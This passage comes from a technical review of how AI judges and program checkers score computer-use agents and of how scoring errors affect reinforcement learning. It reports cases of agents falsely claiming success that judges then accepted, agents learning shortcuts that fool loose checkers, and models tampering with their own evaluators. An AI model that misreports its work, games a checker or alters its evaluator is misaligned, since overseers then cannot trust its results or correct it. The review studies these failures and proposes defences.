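That number no longer describes what judges can do. On *OSReward*'s attempts, GPT-4o's rates also imply a precision of about 70%, while Claude Opus 4.8's imply 86%. But the older result still applies to anyone using an older or cheaper model.

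*CUARewardBench* (October 2025) tested seven open models on 272 human-labeled OSWorld attempts. GLM-4.5V did best under both of the main prompts. When asked only whether the task was done, it accepted 92.8% of successes and rejected 70.7% of failures. When also asked about redundant steps and the first mistake, it accepted only 77.0% of successes but rejected 83.5% of failures. Its overall accuracy barely changed, at 82.0% and 80.1%, so the direction of a judge's errors depends partly on the prompt.

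### How an agent's own account misleads a judge

*OSReward* tested how changes to the judge's input affect its verdicts. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The loss was several times larger on websites, where the typed text shows what the agent was searching for. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and accuracy showed no trend as the number of final screenshots varied from one to sixteen.

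Lù and colleagues' experiments suggest the same thing. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model, judge almost entirely from what the agent had written, without a screenshot or a listing of the final page. Its precision was 60.7%, compared with 64.5% when it had a screenshot.

This reliance causes errors when the agent's account is wrong. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the task was to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote that it had found the right position. The judge repeated this claim and passed the attempt. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

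Agents may often write such things because they haven't checked their work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* classified 122 genuine failures and found that poor planning and failure to check results were more common than wrong clicks or losing track of information. An agent that doesn't detect that a click had no effect will describe the task as finished, and a judge that relies on that description will make the same mistake.

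A list of actions can mislead in the same way, because it records what the agent tried, not what happened. In one *OSReward* case, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, so the list looked like a completed task. But the formula returned zero even though the source figures weren't zero. The judges' prompt included a warning that the history might contain false claims of success and that listed actions might not have worked, so a general warning isn't enough to prevent these errors.

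It is less clear how much of the leniency comes from the agent's stated reasoning. When the team removed the reasoning but kept the actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points and 11.6% of the verdicts changed. Most of the useful information in the text is therefore in the actions. But the 1.8-point drop is a net figure, so it doesn't show whether removing the reasoning reduced false successes.

### Judges that don't lean towards acceptance

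Some recent judges accept failures much less often. The Universal Verifier accepted 1% and 8% of failures in its two tests, though it rejected almost a third of the successes.

*CUA-Universe* (September 2026), which covers environments where agents combine clicking with a command line, reports the best agreement between a model judge and people. Three annotators who couldn't see the judge's scores reviewed 60 attempts in each of 16 applications, half of them accepted by the judge and half rejected. They considered 475 of the 480 accepted attempts full successes and the other five partial successes. They also considered 25 of the 480 rejected attempts full successes. When the results are weighted by how often the judge accepts and rejects attempts, it agreed with the annotators 97.0% of the time.

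This is strong evidence that a judge can be accurate in one set of environments. But the team tested one judge on its own tasks, while *OSReward* gave 27 judges the same prompt across live websites and three operating systems. A developer can't tell from either figure how well a judge would do on a new application.

Dividing the task into criteria may also reduce judges' bias toward leniency. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, people and a judge disagreed on 148 criteria across 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. A criterion such as "the reminder is set for 9 am" leaves the judge less room to rely on a general impression of success. However, the split may also be nearly even because a strong agent produces fewer failures that look like successes than a weak one does.

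### Thinking, resampling and voting

Longer thinking helps judges, but it helps the best ones least. In the *OSReward* tests, it raised the score of the weakest model compared by 2.8 points and that of the strongest by 0.4. GPT-5.5 went from 89.5% to 90.4% at its highest effort setting. That is higher than any score in the table, but the improvement removes fewer than one in ten of the model's errors.

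A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. In tests that added some randomness to the judge's output, 6 to 9% of verdicts changed between runs, although overall accuracy hardly moved. These changes cancel out in a benchmark average but not in training, where each attempt gets its own reward.

A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point better than the best single judge, because the judges tend to fail on the same attempts. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of three judges, each with 89% accuracy, would be right about 97% of the time.

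The team found that on 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, and concluded that the hard part is knowing which judge to trust. But because there are only two possible answers, a pool with one judge that almost always accepts and another that almost always rejects would do nearly as well.

Requiring judges to agree is more useful when the developer can discard the attempts they disagree on. *CUARewardBench* describes a panel that combined two models and two prompts and gave a verdict only when all three of its judgements matched. The published rates imply that the panel was right on 163 of the 272 attempts, wrong on 15 and gave no verdict on 94. A developer collecting attempts for an agent to imitate can leave out those 94. But in GRPO, missing verdicts would leave gaps in many groups, and the agent probably has the most to learn from the undecided attempts.

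A more direct remedy is to make the judge look for evidence. Wang and colleagues trained VeriCUA's judge to do this by penalizing a wrong verdict more if the judge hadn't inspected the software first. In *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a judge turns the instruction into explicit conditions and checks them with tools that read the state of the system and its applications. The tools improved accuracy with every model the team tried. With GPT-5.5, the judge was right on 86.9% of 321 attempts, which isn't comparable with the model's 89.5% in the other test because the attempts differ.

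### What judging costs during training

Judging all 1,019 attempts once cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning needs many more verdicts. The *OSReward* team gives the example of a modest run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task:

200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts

At the same average cost per attempt, this comes to about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $2,300 with GPT-5.5. The team's own 9-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, would cost about $68.

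The team considers the best judges too expensive for training. That may be true for a university group that needs dozens of runs, but $4,000 for judging a run is small compared with the cost of producing the attempts. CUA-Gym's smaller model took about 23,000 GPU-hours to train, which would cost $23,000 even at a dollar an hour. The $4,000 estimate is for a simple judge that reads each attempt once. A judge like the Universal Verifier, which makes 65 model calls for a typical attempt, would need about 3.3 million calls for the same run.

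Some commercial judges are cheap too. Gemini 3 Flash judged the whole set for $2.02, and its accuracy was less than three points below that of Claude Opus 4.8. But it accepted 20% of the failures, compared with 11% for Opus.

### How the team trained OS-Shepherd

OS-Shepherd is an attempt to make an open model both cheap and less lenient. The team built the training data without new human labels.

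1. It collected attempts by its own agents and added others from public datasets. Several strong judges scored them with different selections of screenshots, which produced 321,631 verdicts.
2. It kept an attempt only if the judges were almost unanimous and none of the strongest dissented. About 85% of the attempts passed.
3. An open model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to imitate the reasoning and verdicts of the agreeing judges on 96,600 examples.
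4. The team then looked for attempts that the model misjudged when it gave its most probable answer, but sometimes judged correctly when its output was random. Most were false successes. The model trained on about 3,100 attempts with GRPO, earning 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 for a malformed answer.

These were the results before and after training:

| | Accuracy, all 1,019 | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, hard cases | Success recall | Fail recall |
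|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

On the full set, false acceptances fell from about 232 to 81, while false rejections rose from about 5 to 59. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model stricter, so it caught more failures but also rejected more successes. A version with 35 billion parameters did slightly better on the hard cases and no better on the full set.

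The team points out that OS-Shepherd-9B beats every similarly priced judge on the hard cases, where it scores 60.2% against 57.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. This lead depends on the large share of failures in that set. If successes and failures counted equally, Gemini 3 Flash would lead by 65.2% to 61.9% on the hard cases and by 88.2% to 86.3% overall. OS-Shepherd's real advantages are that it mistakes fewer failures for successes and that developers can run it on their own machines.

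Judges tend to make the same mistakes, as the voting results show, and this also weakens the training labels. The agreement filter removes only attempts the judges disagree on, so a failed attempt that they all accepted would stay in the data, labelled as a success.

### When judges and checkers disagree

*OSReward* also compared its judges with the checkers of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checkers close to 90% of the time on AndroidWorld's phone tasks and about 84% of the time on WebArena's website tasks. Agreement was lowest on OSWorld's desktop tasks, where a pilot study had found that even the best judges disagreed with the checkers about a quarter of the time. In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, pooled across eight judges, the judge accepted an attempt that the checker rejected.

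The checkers' mistakes explain part of this disagreement, though the team interprets it as the same leniency. Cui and colleagues' labels imply that OSWorld's checkers wrongly rejected about 35 of 361 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore match the checkers on at most about 90% of those attempts, and most of its disagreements with them would look like false acceptances.

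Attempt length probably matters too. On OSWorld attempts of more than 16 steps, the judges' agreement with the checkers fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of checker-rejected attempts that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The team attributes this to the judges seeing only five screenshots, which can't confirm a long task. But the team found no general improvement when it tested up to sixteen screenshots, so adding more may not solve the problem.

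*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five models as judges, showing them only the instruction and the final screenshot, and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' checkers. GPT-4o matched the checkers on 91% of macOS tasks, 71% of Windows tasks and 77% of OSWorld's Linux tasks. Newer judges have overtaken these models, and the lower figures could partly reflect worse checkers. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also agreed less with each other on Windows (a kappa of 0.66) and Linux (0.71) than on macOS (0.76). That comparison doesn't involve the checkers, so at least some of the Windows and Linux tasks must be harder to judge from one screenshot.

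On websites, Lù and colleagues had expert labels as well as both kinds of automatic verdict. These are the success rates that each method gave four agents on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Checkers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every agent's success rate, while the checkers underestimated it. For Claude, their estimates were 33 points apart, and the experts' figure was much closer to the judge's. For Qwen2.5-VL, the experts' figure was much closer to the checkers'. Across all five benchmarks in the study, the checkers accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. Both automatic methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

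## What reward errors do to reinforcement learning

How much reward error training can tolerate depends on the kind of error as well as its rate. A judge that passes one failure in five at random mostly slows training down, but a checker that passes only one in fifty can ruin it if those failures have something in common that the agent can learn to repeat.

### The algebra of random errors

Let a be a judge's success recall and b its fail recall. A real success earns an average reward of a. A failure earns 1 − b on average, because that is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The gap between them is

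a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

Statisticians call this number Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect reward and 0 for a coin toss. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the relation in an equivalent form:

expected reward = (a + b − 1) × true reward + (1 − b)

The last term is the same for every attempt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean, leaving only the multiplier. Training pushes in the right direction while J is positive, because successes still earn more than failures on average, and in the wrong direction if J is negative. The hasty sales-commission checker had a J of −1 on the four sample attempts because it scored all of them wrongly.

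GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a success then exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If p is the probability of a bad attempt and η the learning rate, p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Only J can change the sign of this expression. Rad and colleagues therefore predict that training with a positive J reaches the same result as error-free training but takes longer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems while randomly flipping some of the rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

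### A strong judge, worked through

The table shows how the error rates of two judges from *OSReward*, the lenient Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stricter GPT-5.2, would affect training if the errors were random and independent.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Perfect judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success recall, a | 0.975 | 0.730 | 1 |
| Fail recall, b | 0.803 | 0.922 | 1 |
| J = a + b − 1 | 0.778 | 0.652 | 1 |
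| Real successes among accepted attempts, agent succeeds 10% of the time | 35% | 51% | 100% |
| Same, agent succeeds 50% of the time | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of accepting at least one of eight failures | 83% | 48% | 0% |
| Chance of rejecting at least one of eight successes | 18% | 92% | 0% |
| Advantage gap J/σ, agent succeeds 10% of the time | 1.74 | 1.86 | 3.33 |
| Same, agent succeeds 50% of the time | 1.58 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

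Suppose the agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, would accept about 98 of the successes and 177 of the 900 failures, so 35% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. If the agent succeeded half the time, 83% of the attempts the same judge accepted would be real successes.

An agent with a 10% success rate fails all eight attempts in 43% of its groups. A perfect judge would give all eight a reward of 0, and the group would have no effect on training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, would accept at least one of the eight failures 83% of the time. If it accepted exactly one, that attempt would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if that attempt had really succeeded. But random errors favour no particular behaviour, so the resulting updates should largely cancel out over many groups, and the errors mainly add noise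 and waste compute.

False rejections cause the same problem in reverse. If all eight attempts succeed but the judge rejects one, that attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rarely make this error, but GPT-5.2 would reject at least one of the eight 92% of the time.

For a weak agent, the most valuable groups contain one success and seven failures. GPT-5.2 would reject the success in 27% of these groups, and the agent would then learn nothing useful from them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would nearly always accept the success, but would usually accept some of the failures too. GPT-5.2 would get all eight verdicts right in 41% of these groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 21%. This is why GPT-5.2, the stricter judge, has the larger advantage gap at a 10% success rate, despite its lower J. At 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the larger gap. If the developer doesn't divide by σ,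 the gap equals J, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the larger gap at every success rate.

Real errors often cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although some of this may reflect how hard the problems were. Clustering can make a bad checker less harmful. For example, if a checker contains the wrong answer and rejects all eight correct attempts, every reward is 0 and those attempts teach the agent nothing false.

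### Experiments with random errors and wrong answers

Researchers have mostly studied reward errors in mathematics and code, where they can start with a nearly perfect reward and add a known amount of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. With noise rates of up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score in the error-free run, and at 30% it was about two points lower than in that run. They caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that the result does not establish a general limit.

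*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes that noise makes training converge to a worse end point. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from its experiments, depending on the model. They attribute the conflict with Rad and colleagues' prediction of full recovery partly to the training set-up. The runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while the prediction assumes no such penalty.

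In computer use, slower learning is likely to mean a worse agent as well, because attempts are expensive and budgets run out. If progress were proportional to J, a judge with a J of 0.778 would need about 29% more training than a perfect one. For CUA-Gym's smaller model, that would mean roughly 6,500 more GPU-hours.

Reward errors with the same J can also affect training differently, depending on which kind of error is more common. Gupta and Joshi cite code experiments by Rad and colleagues in which two noisy conditions both had a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

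Wrong answer keys do more lasting damage than randomly flipped rewards. Some earlier studies had found that models improve even when every answer in the training data is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one such dataset and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed those and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the rest. Compared with training on error-free data, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Several algorithms meant to compensate for noise did no better than plain GRPO.

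The wrong answers in that dataset came from the model family being trained, so training on them rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Something similar could happen with generated computer tasks. If the model that writes a checker misreads an instruction, an agent trained on that model's trajectories may misread it the same way and earn full reward.

Zhu and Kang also tested human annotation errors. They found and corrected faulty annotations in 372 of 600 tasks that require turning a question into a database query. Across five models, training on the uncorrected tasks gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

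The share of wrong labels that training can tolerate varies a lot between models and subjects. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with none. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but at 50%, Llama models got worse, and so did Qwen models on graph problems.

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used. One of these models gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. It could also reconstruct over half of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen them before, and training a model on material it already knows can make almost any reward seem good enough.

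### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

Suppose a checker accepts every success and rejects every ordinary failure, but always accepts one shortcut that leaves the task undone. Attempts that don't use the shortcut succeed 40% of the time, and the untrained agent uses it once in 100 attempts. An audit before training would show a fail recall of 98.3% and a J of 0.983, far better than any judge in the table.

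In a group with one shortcut and seven honest attempts, three of which succeed, four rewards are 1 and four are 0, so the shortcut gets an advantage of +1. The honest attempts average −0.14 because more of them fail than succeed. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common. Once the agent takes it half the time, the checker's fail recall has fallen to 37.5%, even though its code is unchanged.

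Training favors the shortcut because it gets more reward on average than trying to do the task properly. If the shortcut passed only 30% of the time, training would move the agent away from it. Training would also favor the shortcut much less if the agent's proper attempts succeeded 95% of the time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions. They trained small models on sums with several decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the right answer, and built specific faults into that program.

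| Fault in the checker | What happened to the model's true success rate |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | It rose more slowly but reached a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | It rose more slowly, because the model first had to abandon the format |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | It levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer with a certain harmless word | It levelled off at 64.3% |
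| Accepts any answer with a word linked to a bad way of working | It collapsed to 0.6% |

Training without reward errors reached 85.6%. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped. One of the two faulty words was harmless because the model still did the sums, while the other came with a style of answer in which the model made up the results. A low error rate before training did not prevent collapse. In one comparison, a fault with a lower error rate caused a collapse, while a similar fault with a higher rate only made progress level off.

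Accepting near misses is the reward error most relevant to computer use, because the most common error in OSReward was accepting an agent that had stopped just short of the goal. If the arithmetic result carries over, an agent trained on such a judge would learn to nearly finish tasks but would not improve beyond that.

Loose checks don't always do harm, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) trained models on programming problems whose ordinary unit tests accepted some wrong programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet these programs did not become more common during training. The paper reports that the gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Apparently the models never found a reliable way to write wrong programs that passed.

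CUA-Gym hides the setup scripts from the agent that writes the checker, which keeps some repeatable errors out of the reward. But this doesn't prevent loose checks, which an agent could exploit during training.

### ZeroGUI's experiment with computer-use agents

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained separate computer-use agents on rewards from different versions of a judge and compared the results. Gupta and Joshi's claim that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist" is therefore too strong.

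GPT-4o wrote the training tasks from screenshots, and a 7-billion-parameter agent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, attempted them. The judge was an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of the agent's attempts by hand to measure each version of the judge. They then trained an agent with each version and tested each agent with OSWorld's checkers on tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and the media player VLC.

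| What the judge received | Votes | Precision | Success recall | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All screenshots and the agent's own text | One | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | One | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots | Four, which must all agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Training with the judge that recognised the most successes produced the worst agent, while the best agent came from a judge that missed almost half of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that false acceptances hurt training more than false rejections. They suggest that an agent can learn what to do from a reward of 1 but gets less guidance from a reward of 0. A judge that received only the final screenshot had low precision and recall, and the agent trained with it also did poorly.

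The experiment is small, with one agent per judge in the table, and the whole range from 24.0% to 27.2% amounts to a few tasks in three applications. The order of the results does fit the algebra. If a fifth of the labelled attempts were real successes, J/σ would be 1.08 for the judge that read the agent's text, 1.15 for the one that saw only screenshots and 1.16 with voting. But the last two values are almost equal, so random errors alone would not explain why voting helped. Voting may have removed errors that the agent could learn to cause, or the improvement may be due to chance.

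The published figures imply that voting cut the judge's false acceptances by about 40% but also rejected a sixth of the successes that a single vote would have accepted. Four votes with independent errors would have removed far more false acceptances, so the judge must often have made the same mistake across votes.

In the full experiment, the agent's success rate rose from 17.7% to 20.2% on all of OSWorld and from 11.3% to 15.8% on the feasible tasks alone. These averages imply that the agent got worse at the 30 impossible tasks, with correct answers falling from about 27 to about 21. Yang and colleagues think false acceptances may have made it overconfident. Adding impossible tasks to the training set limited this decline. In the three-application test, an agent trained with them handled 41.3% of the impossible tasks correctly, compared with 22.1% for one trained without them.

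Wang and colleagues say CUA-Gym uses program checks because noise from model judges destabilises training. ZeroGUI's agents still improved, even though nearly 40% of the attempts its judge accepted were failures, and so did the agents that Xue and Cui trained with better judges. However, these runs were fairly short, and an agent may need many more updates to find an error it can exploit.

### One model trained on both kinds of reward

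Cai and colleagues trained four models on the same math problems, once with a rule-based checker that compares final answers and once with a language model's verdicts. They also tried an appeals system, in which a small language model re-examines answers the checker has rejected. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Checker | Model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and corrected updates |
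|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the checker gave better results than training with the judge for every model, and the Llama model ended up worse than it started when it trained on the judge's verdicts. This is good evidence for checkers in mathematics, where rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer (Gupta and Joshi put their precision at 0.99 or more). Checkers for computer tasks have not shown this precision. In Scale AI's test, for example, all 38 corrupted documents earned most or all of the reward.

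Appeals alone lowered the score in three of the four cases. The best results came from using appeals to estimate the checker's success recall, a, and then changing the size of the updates. Each accepted attempt gets a weight of 1 − a and each rejected one a weight of −a. If a is 0.85, the weights are +0.15 and −0.85. A real success then has an average weight of

0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0

and a failure has an average weight of −(a + b − 1). Training pushes failures down and leaves successes alone, which makes successes more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1. Correcting the rewards themselves wouldn't work in GRPO. Any correction that adds the same number to every reward, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, disappears when the algorithm normalises the group.

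Someone could apply this correction to computer tasks by sending a sample of rejected attempts to a judge. But the judge would need to be much less lenient than most, because wrongly accepting many of these attempts would make the checker look stricter than it is and distort the correction. The method also assumes that errors are independent of the task, and Zhu and Kang found that it failed when the answer keys were wrong.

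### Why a judge's accuracy changes with the agent

Developers usually measure a judge's error rates once, on attempts by an existing agent, and then use the judge to train a different agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) tested whether those rates stay the same when the agent changes. The main data are 35 public sets of code fixes for the same 250 software problems, produced by one agent program running on different models. Tests had already shown which fixes worked. Three judges read only the fixes.

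All three judges accepted a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents, even when Li compared failures on the same problem. The pattern held in a later test with eight versions of another coding agent. The rank correlation between an agent's ability and how often the judges accepted its failures was 0.94, and J fell as the agents improved.

A likely reason is that a weak agent's failures are often obvious, while a strong agent tends to fail on a detail. The same should be true of computer tasks, where it is easier to notice that an agent never opened the right menu than that it filled in only 19 of 20 cells. Still, Li's main evidence concerns code, and some of the "failed" fixes may have been correct, because the tests are sometimes wrong and nobody has yet reviewed the fixes by hand.

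Knowing the judge's old error rates may not help. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time and the judge has Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, so it accepts 58.6% of attempts. A new version of the agent also succeeds 50% of the time, but its failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 19.7%. The judge now accepts 63.8% of attempts, which looks like an improvement of 5.2 points. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives

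(0.638 − 0.197) / 0.778 = 0.566

The apparent improvement has grown to 6.6 points, although the true improvement is zero. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

A developer who tracks only precision could miss the problem during training, because precision rises with the agent's success rate even if the judge gets no better. If the agent succeeds half the time, the judge could accept every failure and still have a precision of 49%. But J would then be slightly negative, and the agent would learn nothing useful.

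The evidence from computer use is more reassuring but limited. The precision of Xue and colleagues' judge did not decline steadily during training, though their samples were small and precision is the less informative measure. Li also randomly varied whether judges of coding agents saw the agent's final message, and found no effect on false acceptances. ZeroGUI found that showing a judge the agent's text did harm, but that text came from every step of an on-screen attempt, which gives false claims more chances to mislead the judge.

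One response is to keep training the judge as the agent changes. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* proposes alternating between training the two. The judge learns to prefer the action in a trusted demonstration over the action the current agent would take at the same point in a task. The agent then trains on the judge's scores, and the cycle repeats with the agent's new mistakes.

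The judge scores each step, and the reward for the whole attempt is the lowest of these scores or a smoothed version of it. Suppose nineteen steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1. The average is 0.91, but the minimum is 0.1, so an agent can't make up for a serious mistake with many easy steps. But one wrong score can give a good attempt a low reward. If the judge wrongly gave a low score to 2% of good steps, about a third of perfect 20-step attempts would get a low reward.

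The paper claims the best precision so far on AgentRewardBench and competitive results for its 7-billion-parameter agent on three other benchmarks. Two of those, ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, test whether a model can locate things on a screen, so they are weak evidence of whether the agent finishes more tasks. The method also shares a weakness with imitation, because the judge learns to mark down actions that are different but equally good.

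### Reward hacking and spot checks

An agent can hack its reward without intending to. If it stumbles on behaviour that earns an undeserved reward, training reinforces that behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe many cases with language models. In one set of experiments, the reward for mathematics problems came from a judge that returned only pass or fail, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed. Within about 170 steps, most of the collapsed models had settled into giving answers with no content.

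Program checks are vulnerable too. With one deterministic checker for logic puzzles, the measured reward and the true success rate began to diverge around step 250. Across 13 leading models, agents exploited script-based graders for tool-use tasks at rates from 0 to 22.3%.

Reward hacking is worst when the agent can alter its own evaluator. In experiments that allowed this, models tried to tamper with the evaluator, failed, returned to honest work, and later tampered successfully. This happened most readily when honest work rarely earned a reward. Computer-use agents face some of this risk because their checkers read files and settings on a machine the agent controls. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the checker's code and expected answers off that machine and by assigning tasks the agent can sometimes complete. In one audit of tool-use graders, closing the known loopholes cut exploits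 from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success.

An agent can also learn to hack its reward from imitation data. Researchers trained six models on trajectories, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the trajectories by true success removed the problem, whereas filtering with the same faulty reward would keep the hacks because they pass.

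Making the judge stricter about known exploits helps for a while. One team retrained a judge on the inputs that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused in the team's experiments. A new search then found other inputs that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

Occasional use of a correct checker only partly offsets the effects of a faulty one. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Egashira and colleagues alternated the two. With the correct checker used every 10 steps, learning that had plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker every second step, and even then the model kept up the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker.

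People can't score half of all attempts, so human spot checks are better suited to detecting checker errors than to supplying the reward. Suppose 3% of the attempts that a checker accepts use the same shortcut. A reviewer who looks at 100 randomly chosen accepted attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and can then stop the run and repair the checker. If the share is 1%, the chance is 63%. Reviewing 100 attempts would take nearly 80 hours at the pace of OSReward's labelling, which used three annotators per attempt. A single reviewer would need less time but would miss more.

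The reviewer should look at new attempts throughout the run, because a shortcut too rare to find at the start may be common a few hundred steps later. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training. Li also favours checking current outputs by hand, and found that a judge saves little of this work. Adding the judge's verdicts to 80 human-labelled tasks narrowed the uncertainty in a comparison between two agents by only 5%.

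## Whether more environments make better agents

An agent can learn from a reward only in the software the reward covers, however accurate the reward is. Wang and colleagues argue that the range of environments limits the training of computer-use agents as much as the number of tasks does, and that mock applications can widen that range.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes between adding tasks and adding environments to a training set. A new task changes the goal, the constraints or the starting data, but the software still responds to each action as before. A new environment has its own rules for how it responds to actions. By this definition, adding a thousand tasks in the same spreadsheet program adds no new environments.

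### Two models trained on CUA-Gym

Wang and colleagues trained two open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on 10,858 of their tasks.

| Benchmark | Smaller model, before | After | Larger model, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

On OSWorld-Verified, training raised the smaller model's score to that of the untrained larger one. The biggest improvements were in spreadsheets, the code editor VS Code and tasks that span several applications. But CUA-Gym's 16 desktop applications are the same kinds of program that OSWorld uses, such as office software, browsers and media players. The benchmark therefore mainly tests new tasks in familiar kinds of software.

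WebArena is a better test of unfamiliar software because its sites are separate from the 94 mock applications. The gains there were much smaller, at about 30 extra successes for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one if the team ran all 812 tasks. The gain of 16 could easily be chance. Poor transfer may explain the small gains, but so may a shortage of web tasks in training, since they seem to make up only about a seventh of CUA-Gym.

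The largest runs used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs. The smaller model also learned to issue several actions in one step, which shortened its attempts by 33 to 45%. Because the benchmark limits steps rather than actions, part of the improvement may come from fitting more actions into the same number of steps.

To test whether more tasks help, the team trained the smaller model on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. All three runs started from the same model, which had already been trained to imitate Claude's attempts and scored about 53%. The run with 12,000 tasks improved earliest and reached the highest score, while the other two levelled off closer to 53%. These results are fairly good evidence that more tasks help on OSWorld-Verified, but they don't isolate the effect of more environments.

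### Ten environments or eighty

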